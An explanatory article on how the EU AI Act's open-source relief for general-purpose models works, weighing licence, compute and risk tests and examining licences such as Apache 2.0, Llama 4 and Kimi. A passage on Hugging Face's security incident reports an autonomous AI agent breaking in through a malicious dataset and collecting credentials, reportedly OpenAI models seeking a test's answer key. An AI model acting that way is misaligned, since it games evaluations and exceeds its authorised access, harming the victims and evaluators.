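# Whether EU Open-Source Relief Should Turn on Licensing, Compute Scale or Marginal Risk

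## What relief do open-source models get under the AI Act, and where does it stop?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into many kinds of product. Examples include OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

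Some developers keep such a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves (most are called weights). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence terms. Under the Act, a free and open-source licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Act exempts developers who release models under such a licence from some of the documentation it requires of others.

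That relief ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Whether the relief should end there, and whether a licence should qualify a model for it at all, depends on the relief's purpose.

### The rule in three steps

To work out what relief applies, a developer has to answer three questions in order. Is the model a general-purpose AI model? Does its release meet the open-source conditions? Is the model a systemic-risk model?

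The Act sets no numerical threshold for a general-purpose model, defining it as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of products. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a model should count if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission chose this measure because it reflects both the number of parameters and the number of training examples, and is typically proportional to their product. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes around 10^23 FLOP.

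The compute threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it is unusually versatile.

Chapter V puts its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A developer that gives its model away is still covered if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, and the Commission treats the developer, not the repository's host, as the provider. Developers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it.

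The open-source conditions are in Article 53(2) of the Act and are repeated in Article 54(6). The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution. The provider must also publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model with a research-only licence does not qualify, nor does a model with a permissive licence whose architecture is secret. The Commission adds a condition from the Act's preamble that the provider may not charge for any of these rights.

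*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can become a systemic-risk model. Either it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider can contest the presumption. The open-source relief does not apply to a model with systemic-risk status, whatever its licence.

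Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose text model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it under a qualifying licence. The model meets the open-source conditions, so the laboratory gets the relief unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The laboratory then trains a successor with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it under the same licence, with the same information. The successor is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the laboratory loses the relief for that model even though it is as open as the first.

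The relief therefore matters roughly between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP of training compute, because providers of models below that range usually have no duties to be relieved of, and providers of models above it usually get no relief. Within this hundredfold range, whether a provider gets relief depends on the model's licence.

### What the relief lifts and what it leaves

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. Under point (a), the provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and national authorities can request this documentation. Under point (b), the provider must give companies that want to build the model into their own products the information they need to understand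 its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and point (d) requires a public summary of the content used in training.

The relief lifts (a) and (b), both of which require detailed documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the file for authorities includes the training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. The information for product builders covers intended tasks, integration requirements, and the type and origin of the training data, among other things.

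The relief also lifts the Article 54 duty, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office on the provider's behalf. Lifting this duty saves a foreign developer the cost of a representative, but it also leaves the AI Office without a contact in the EU, even though the developer's remaining duties still apply.

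Open-source providers have the same copyright and training-data duties as other providers. *Recital 104*, part of the preamble that sets out the purpose of the Act's rules, explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright. A person can download all of a model's weights and still be unable to tell whether a particular novel was in the training set. An open-source provider must therefore still identify and honour the reservations of rights that authors and publishers make, and publish a summary of the training content. It must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, because the exemption in Article 53(2) does not cover that duty.

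On top of all the other duties, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

| Duty | General-purpose model without open-source relief | General-purpose model with open-source relief | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
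| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for product builders, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

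The table does not apply to most people who adapt someone else's open model. The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for their own purpose, as a new provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the Article 53 duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, a modification of that size makes the modifier the provider of another systemic-risk model, subject to the Article 55 duties.

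Outside Chapter V, open-source general-purpose AI models get no relief from Article 25(4). It requires suppliers to high-risk AI systems, the products that the Act regulates most strictly, to agree in writing with the product's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of other free and open-source components are exempt. It is unclear how a developer who posts weights for anyone to download would make written agreements with strangers. The question is not yet pressing, because the rules for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027.

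### Why the line has two parts

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one because generative AI was spreading rapidly, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

Developers of open models, including Stability AI, objected to the drafts. Stability AI suggested amendments in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, arguing that a corporation with a well-staffed compliance department might manage the proposed duties, but that the everyday developers and independent researchers who share and improve thousands of open models could not. It wanted duties to be proportionate to a model's actual or intended use.

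The December 2023 compromise partly addressed this complaint by sorting models into two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document their work and address copyright, but only providers of the most capable models would have safety duties. Open-source developers got relief from documentation in the lower tier and none in the upper. The tiers depend on what a model can do rather than what people use it for, which departs from the principle Stability AI had proposed.

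Recital 102 gives two reasons for the relief. Openly licensed models "can contribute to research and innovation in the market" and offer opportunities for economic growth. They also "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if the provider publishes the parameters and the information on architecture and use. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the second reason as grounds for lifting only the transparency duties. Requiring a developer to write up the information again for officials adds little if the public already has it.

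By writing "should be considered", Parliament and Council told regulators to treat open models as transparent once the provider has published certain information. They did not find that the models are transparent. The information that must be published is also much narrower than the documentation that providers are excused from producing. For example, a set of weights does not show how much energy the training took, or which evaluations the developer ran and with what results.

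The argument from research and growth would support almost any relief, since every duty burdens developers. It doesn't explain why relief should stop at documentation or at 10^25 FLOP. The limit comes from *Recital 104*, where Parliament and the Council wrote that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt a model that presents a systemic risk.

### Two disputes under one name

"The open-source exemption" can refer to either of two things, and the arguments for one do not apply to the other.

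When a university group or a ten-person company publishes a model that is useful but well behind the best, people disagree about whether it should have to write a technical file for the AI Office, keep it up to date for as long as the model is available, and appoint a representative in the EU. These tasks take hours of skilled work that would otherwise go into research, but regulators and product builders may need the information and may not find it in the published material.

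Another dispute is whether an open licence should excuse the developer of one of the world's most capable models from testing it for dangerous capabilities before release and reducing the risks it finds. The people who could be harmed are members of the public who never downloaded the model. Publishing the weights may reduce the need for a separate description of the architecture, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested the model before release.

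The Act gives no relief from the safety duties for systemic-risk models, however open the model is. It does relieve open-source developers of paperwork, but only if their model doesn't have systemic-risk status. The two rules are easy to confuse because a model that acquires this status becomes subject to the safety duties and loses the paperwork relief at the same moment. A legislature could separate these effects by imposing Article 55 on a very capable open model while still sparing its developer the documentation for product builders, on the ground that the published material serves them well enough.

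There is a fair case for joining them. A supervisor judging whether a developer assessed its risks properly will want to see the technical documentation, and the developer will have produced much of it during the assessment anyway. But this argument applies much less to the information owed to product builders, because it is based on what supervisors need.

### Three tests and five standards for judging them

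Three tests could decide who gets relief. Under a licence test, relief depends on the rights the developer grants and the material it publishes. Under a compute test, it depends on how much computation went into training. Under a marginal-risk test, it depends on how much risk the release adds to that already posed by available tools and information. Article 53(2) combines a licence test with systemic-risk status, which is usually triggered by compute. It does not include a marginal-risk test.

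Any of these can look attractive on its own terms, so it helps to set standards for a good dividing line first. Five seem reasonable.

The test for open-source relief should match the relief's purpose. If developers don't have to provide documentation because the information is already public, the test should identify models whose information really is public. A test meant to keep safety duties on dangerous models should identify which models are dangerous. The same test may do one of these well and the other badly.

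A developer should be able to tell before release whether its model qualifies for the open-source relief. A training compute threshold helps with this because developers book their computing capacity before training starts. The Act relies on this when it requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. A test based on what users later do with a model could not be applied until after release.

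A developer should not be able to gain relief by rewording a licence or rearranging a training run if nothing that matters about the model changes.

The test for relief should be inexpensive to apply. The Commission gave this as a reason for using compute to define general-purpose models, because many actors have to work out whether the law covers them and most of them are not large. An exemption from paperwork loses much of its value if a ten-person company must hire a consultant to find out whether it qualifies.

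Finally, it should keep up with technology. Developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed figure corresponds to a more capable model five years later. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

These standards conflict. Tests that are easy to apply and give an early answer tend to rely on a proxy, an easily observed stand-in for what the rule is meant to address, and the two can diverge. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but also the most suitable approach at present. A direct assessment of risk would be closer to the purpose of the safety duties, but someone would have to carry it out and someone else would have to check it. How much effort to spend on accuracy depends on the dispute. A mistake about paperwork wastes some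 staff time or leaves a gap in a file, while a mistake about safety duties could be much more serious, which is a reason to accept a more demanding test for those duties.

### The law in December 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

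The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act with effect from late July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions, but left the open-source relief unchanged. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes in Articles 51 and 53. Article 54 also reads as it did in 2024.

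Providers can follow voluntary codes of practice to show that they comply. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission may no longer give a code general validity across the Union by a formal act. It can still assess whether a code is adequate, and providers can still rely on one that passes. Formal technical standards would go further by giving providers a legal presumption that they comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

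Much of the detail on the relief therefore still depends on the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so they are close to binding for a developer who must soon decide how to release a model. The compute threshold is easier to change than the rest of the rule, because the *Digital Omnibus* kept the Commission's power to amend the threshold by delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, extendable by another three. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026.

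## Does releasing a model under an open licence justify lighter duties?

Two laboratories that train equally capable models with between roughly 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP of compute can face different EU paperwork requirements because they release them under different licences. Developers of open models defend this difference mainly by arguing that anyone can examine what they release. They also argue that open models help research and widen competition, but that is a separate argument and would hold even for a model with no documentation.

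### What people can do with the weights

Most people use a closed model by sending text to a hosted service and getting text back. The company that runs the service decides which requests to refuse and can replace the model at any time. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, look at its internal calculations, train it further, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later.

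EleutherAI, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future put this case to EU lawmakers in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, in July 2023, during the negotiations over the final Act. EleutherAI and LAION are research groups that publish models and datasets, and GitHub and Hugging Face run two of the main websites for sharing them. The organisations argued that open release lets academics, regulators and the public look for bias and security flaws themselves.

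One of their examples is Pythia, a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI also published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Researchers have used the set to study how readily a model repeats passages from its training data and how bias in the data carries over into the output. They could not do this through a hosted service that offers only the finished model.

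Another example is Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an open image model trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset. A reporter searched the dataset and found specific images that encouraged the behaviour. The reporter could not have done this with the weights alone, and a developer can get the open-source relief without publishing its dataset. Pythia also goes well beyond what the Act requires. The best examples of open research tend to come from projects that published much more than the relief requires.

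The competition argument depends less on disclosure. Adapting an existing large model costs a fraction of what it costs to train one from scratch, so a small company can build on a model it could not have afforded to train. EleutherAI and its co-signatories pointed to developers who had adapted EleutherAI's models to Spanish and German, and to research institutions that had released models in languages that commercial developers tend to neglect, such as Basque.

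The current statement of the case for open-weight models is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter aimed at US rather than EU policymakers. It is dated 24 July, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face. A week before the letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the release had led US policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. It also notes that wider use of open models could sell more chips for Nvidia, which led the campaign with Microsoft.

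The signatories wrote that startups, universities and public bodies can build on open-weight models without paying top prices for every task, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many independent teams can test an open model and fix its weaknesses. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights on release, but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

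Much of the letter is an argument against prohibiting open weights, which the AI Act does not do. A reader could accept the whole letter and still want open developers to record how much energy they used in training.

The letter's argument about defence does have a well-documented example from the same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the company's own account of an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which got in through a malicious dataset and collected credentials. The security team first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted language models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis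 took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model had powered the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruders were OpenAI models trying to get the answer key to a test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run in-house, but said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

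The security team needed only the weights and permission to use them, so a licence that forbade redistribution would have served it just as well. The incident therefore supports the open-source relief only if lighter paperwork persuades some developers to publish weights they would otherwise withhold. That is plausible for small developers, but neither the 2023 paper nor the 2026 letter estimates how often paperwork changes the decision.

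### What the developers asked for in 2023

The 2023 paper is more cautious about documentation than the final Act. Its signatories observed that source code is usually enough to explain how ordinary software behaves. They wrote that how an AI system works also depends on its training data, training code and evaluation sets, which are "not immediately apparent from inspecting the final AI system". They concluded that documentation matters more for AI than for other software.

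They therefore accepted baseline duties for all foundation models (then the term for what the Act calls general-purpose models) on the market, including technical documentation, data governance and risk assessment. They objected to other parts of Parliament's draft, most strongly to a formal quality management system, which assumes a finished product and staff who know the law. They also opposed compulsory independent auditors, and asked who in a loose group of volunteers would keep records for ten years. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as such a group before it became a legal entity.

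Lawmakers dropped the duties that the six organisations had found hardest, so Article 53 as adopted requires neither a quality management system nor an independent audit. They also spared open developers the technical documentation that the six had been willing to accept. However, the six also wanted uploads to a public repository not to count as placing a model on the market, so their baseline might not have applied to many of the models they had in mind. The Commission has since taken the view that such uploads do count.

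### How much of the paperwork do weights replace?

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documents that the relief waives. *Annex XI* covers the file for authorities, and *Annex XII* covers the information for companies that build the model into products. The table covers each of their main items.

| Item | Where the Act requires it | Do downloadable weights show it? | Must an open-source provider publish it anyway? |
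|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Annexes XI and XII | Yes, together with the code that runs the model | Yes |
| Inputs, outputs and instructions for integration | Annexes XI and XII | Partly | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for design choices | Annex XI | No | No |
| Type, origin and filtering of the training data | Annexes XI and XII | No, apart from passages the model has memorised | Partly, in the public summary of training content |
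| Training compute and training time | Annex XI | No | No |
| Energy use | Annex XI | No | No |
| Results of the developer's evaluations | Article 53(1)(a), with details in Annex XI for systemic-risk models only | No, but anyone can run new tests | No, apart from a description of capabilities and limitations |

The weights document a model's architecture better than a written description does. A weights file contains labelled arrays of numbers, whose sizes show how large the model is and how its layers fit together, and the accompanying code supplies the rest. A written description might contain mistakes, but the model will not run if the code and the arrays do not match.

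Product builders still get most of the information listed in Annex XII when a model qualifies for the relief. To qualify, a provider must publish information on the model's use, which the European Commission expects to cover at least the inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and technical means of integration. A builder can also try the model on its own task before committing to it. The main gap is information on the training data, and the public summary that every provider must publish partly fills it.

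Much of the file for authorities, however, concerns how the developer made the model, and the weights are only the end product. Training compute is one example. A common rule of thumb estimates it at six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on one trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^23 on fifteen trillion. The first figure is below the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and the second is well above it. The weight files would have the same size and layout in both cases, so someone with only the weights could not tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

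Energy use is hidden for the same reason. Annex XI lets a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources used, but outsiders usually don't know those either.

Evaluation gives the two sides the most to argue about. Anyone with the weights can test the model, which may be more informative than reading the developer's own results. EleutherAI and its co-signatories noted that researchers with access to open models had cleared up misunderstandings about reported scores, and that false claims about a closed model are much harder to disprove. But a good score means little if the test questions were in the training data, and outsiders often can't check whether they were. New tests also don't show which tests the developer ran before release. Still, the relief deprives authorities of less information than one might expect, because Annex XI requires a detailed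 account of evaluation methods only for systemic-risk models, which get no relief.

Defenders of the relief can also point out that the public never sees the Annex XI file, which authorities receive on request and must keep confidential. The provider of a closed model can therefore comply fully while outside researchers learn nothing about its architecture. Researchers can examine an open model directly, but the relief leaves officials less well informed about its training. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the officials need. Public weights are very useful for checking a model for bias, but they do not help officials compare the energy use of twenty models.

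The relief may also save developers less work than it seems to. Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small laboratory's documentation could be short even without the relief.

### What developers publish voluntarily

The gaps would matter less if open developers filled them voluntarily. Some do, but most publicly released models come without their training code or datasets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Downloads have also shifted towards models that disclose less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

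*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to how people use the finished model. Companies with open flagship models tended to score higher than those with closed ones, but the open developers split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. The average for all 13 companies was about 41. Many of the indicators have no counterpart in the Act's annexes, so the scores do not measure compliance with it. But training data and training compute, which a model's weights do not reveal, were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Even AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024, did not do so in 2025.

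Documentation also varies among the most popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card (the page on which a developer describes a model), 425 had an explicit licence, 376 had safety-specific fields, and only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. Warnings were often too general to be useful, stating for example that the model may generate harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested it. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard form whether they had trained a model on another model's output.

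Chae and colleagues found no sign that user demand leads more popular models to have better documentation. In their sample, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a model's documentation contained. The count depended instead on who developed the model. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a model card can mention security without providing useful information about it, and all 500 models in the sample were popular.

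A wider comparison suggests that popular models are more likely to have a model card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covers public Hugging Face repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Of the three million model repositories, 66% had a card, compared with almost all of the top 500. The paper also cites an earlier finding that 37.8% of models on the site declare a licence in machine-readable form. A model with no licence at all cannot qualify for the open-source relief, because nobody has granted the rights that the Act requires.

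They mainly wanted to find out how developers respond to the Act. They searched about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps, and two coders independently sorted the 2,000 that matched their search terms. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, actually mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph, and some of those statements passed the responsibility on to users. Nine owners claimed that the Act did not apply, and one of them had mistaken the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for a threshold in the Act itself.

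Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many developers do not mention the Act because they are relying on the open-source relief, and that this reliance is often misplaced because many repositories lack a card or a licence. They acknowledge that this is a guess. Most of the repositories probably contain nothing that Chapter V covers, the Act does not require developers with relief to announce it on a model card, and companies may deal with compliance elsewhere. The study does show that visitors to the site can seldom tell from a model card whether its owner has considered the Act.

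### The same weights under another licence

Safety advocates object that a licence is a poor guide to danger. If a developer publishes the same weights under both a permissive licence and a research-only one, someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download either copy and get the same answers. The licence restrains companies that worry about being sued, but does little to deter criminals. Chae and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model usually has no practical means of seeing what people do with it.

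Anthropic, which did not sign the July letter, took a similar position in its reply. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having sought a ban. But it wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for less capable ones such as those from startups and academia. It also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, it argued, an attacker with a capable model might weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against that virus would take years. Hugging Face's experience concerns computer security, where a defender can fix a vulnerability within days, so it doesn't settle the argument about biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories have commercial interests on the other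 side.

Defenders of the EU rule can accept the whole objection. The relief lifts duties to provide information, so the licence only has to indicate that information is available, not how dangerous the model is. The developer with two copies at two addresses would have the same safety duties, if any, for both. The Act already ties safety duties to capability regardless of licence, as Anthropic asks.

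This answers the criticism that the EU exempts dangerous models because they are open. It is a weaker defence of the relief itself, partly because one of the duties removed, appointing an authorised representative, has nothing to do with publishing information.

The file for authorities also has some bearing on safety, even for models below the threshold. It records the training compute, which determines whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and describes the training methods, which could help the Commission decide whether to designate a smaller model. The Commission can still demand information from an open-source provider, but the provider had no duty to record it at the time. If a volunteer group built the model and has since broken up, there may be nothing to hand over.

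An open licence also doesn't itself make information about a model public. A university might release a model for research only, together with its full dataset, training code and energy records. A company might release another under a permissive licence with only its architecture and a page of instructions. The university has disclosed far more, but only the company gets the relief. Transparency comes from the duty to publish certain information, which could apply under any licence. The licence adds the right to modify the model, sell products based on it and pass it on. These rights matter a great deal to startups, so they support the argument for relief based on research and growth. Under that argument, the relief rewards developers for giving away something useful, and lawmakers would have to weigh its benefits against the information that authorities lose.

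The case for relief is therefore much stronger for the Annex XII information, most of which product builders get anyway, than for the Annex XI file. Lawmakers could narrow this difference by making relief conditional on publishing more. Disclosing energy use and training compute, for example, would take two lines on a model card. Some advocates of open models already favour more disclosure. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, repeats the company's view that some documentation duties are redundant for open-source models without systemic risk. But it also regrets that the draft reserved information on energy use and certain evaluations for authorities, and it favours more disclosure to the public.

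## Can restrictive licences gain relief by calling themselves open source?

If the relief rewards developers for giving something away, it matters whether they do. Openwashing is presenting a model as open source while withholding rights or information that the label implies. For example, a developer might write a licence that bars large competitors from using the model, or publish the weights without disclosing how it made them.

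In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University compared more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. Developers used the term "open source" widely, but many of the models were open-weight at best, and many providers withheld information about their training data. The AI Act was about to attach legal benefits to the term, and the researchers warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence.

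Dingemanse and Liesenfeld began an index of AI models' open-source claims in July 2023. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025) and has since become the European Open Source AI Index. In its May 2025 results, YuLan-Mini was rated highly open, but OpenGPT-X, a German project, fell short of its own claims to be open source. Large American companies are evidently not the only ones that overstate their openness.

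Before the Act, the open-source label mainly brought goodwill and free improvements from outside developers. The relief adds a direct saving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. The relief removes only the documentation and EU representative requirements, so the saving on a general-purpose model is probably much smaller. Still, if the label alone were enough to qualify, companies with restrictive licences would have a financial reason to use it.

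### What the licence has to allow

Relief depends on the terms of the licence, not on whether the developer calls it open source, although the Act is vague about how far a developer may limit the four rights it names. Yew and colleagues saw this vagueness as a loophole for openwashing. A month after they published, the European Commission's guidelines closed much of that loophole.

The Commission reads each right broadly, and a licence that lacks any one of them does not qualify. Anyone interested must be able to access the model without payment, although the developer may verify users for security reasons. The developer must promise not to charge for use of the model and not to enforce its intellectual property against users. People must be free to modify and distribute the model, and they may release modified versions on proprietary terms. The developer may still require credit, or require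 others to distribute the model on the same or comparable terms.

The Commission also lists examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain a further licence
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

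A developer might grant all four rights in its licence but collect payment in another way. The Commission therefore counts it as payment when a developer requires a support contract, or offers the model only on its own website with advertising. Demanding personal data also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for the model's security and makes no money from it. The rule on personal data covers some of the sign-up forms that Yew and colleagues list among openwashing tactics. Optional extras are allowed, so a company can publish a basic model under an open licence and sell a premium version.

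### Apache, Llama and Kimi

Here is how the conditions apply to some well-known licences. Kimi has two licences because Moonshot AI changed its terms between versions.

| Licence | Terms that matter most | Does it meet the licence conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| Llama 4 Community License | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users; no rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | No |
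| Kimi K2, modified MIT licence | Display the model's name in very large commercial products | Arguable, probably yes |
| Kimi K3 License | Separate agreement for larger companies that host models for others | No |

The Apache License 2.0 was released in 2004, originally for ordinary software. It gives everyone a free and permanent right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The Commission would accept all of these requirements as attribution. Redistributors can put their own terms on their modifications.

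One clause withdraws the patent rights granted by the licence from any user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent. Read strictly, this is neither attribution nor a condition on redistribution. But it affects only people who start such a lawsuit, and the Commission accepts that open-source licences contain various other terms. The AI Office seems very unlikely to reject one of the most familiar open-source licences over this clause.

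Meta's Llama licence has been the standard example of openwashing since July 2023. When Meta announced Llama 2, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg praised open source for letting more developers build with new technology. Fortune (2023) pointed out a little-noticed clause requiring any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a licence from Meta. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* still contain the clause.

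The Commission's own example of a disqualifying term is a requirement to obtain a further licence above a set number of monthly users, which describes Meta's clause almost exactly. One could object that the clause applies to very few companies, and that a model open to everyone else does nearly as much for research and growth as a fully open one. The clause counts users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million later is unaffected.

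Llama 4 has a more basic problem in Europe. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, part of the licence, withholds the rights in any multimodal model from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, meaning that they handle more than one kind of material, such as text and images. A start-up in Berlin therefore has no licence to modify or distribute them. A contributor to *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quoted this exclusion and asked people to stop calling Llama open source. The Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of the term. Whichever definition the EU uses, an exemption meant to help the European economy can hardly extend to a model that European companies may not use.

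Kimi K2 is the closest case. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one condition to the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. A commercial product that uses the model must prominently display "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Maffulli (2025) asked the Open Source Initiative's licensing mailing list about this condition in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, where "badgeware" means software whose licence makes users show the developer's name or logo.

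The Commission's text supports both answers. It permits restrictions that ensure attribution but rules out restrictions on use that start at a certain number of users, and the requirement to display the name fits both descriptions. K2 probably passes, because a company above the threshold doesn't need permission or owe anything, whereas the Commission's example concerns an additional licence. The clause is still badly drafted. In the same discussion, Duan (2025) wondered whether someone who uses Kimi only to clean a dataset for training another model has to display the name. It was also unclear how to count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense the model.

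Moonshot AI dropped the name "modified MIT" for its next model, K3. Under the licence in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a company that offers "Model as a Service" and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The term means giving others access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.

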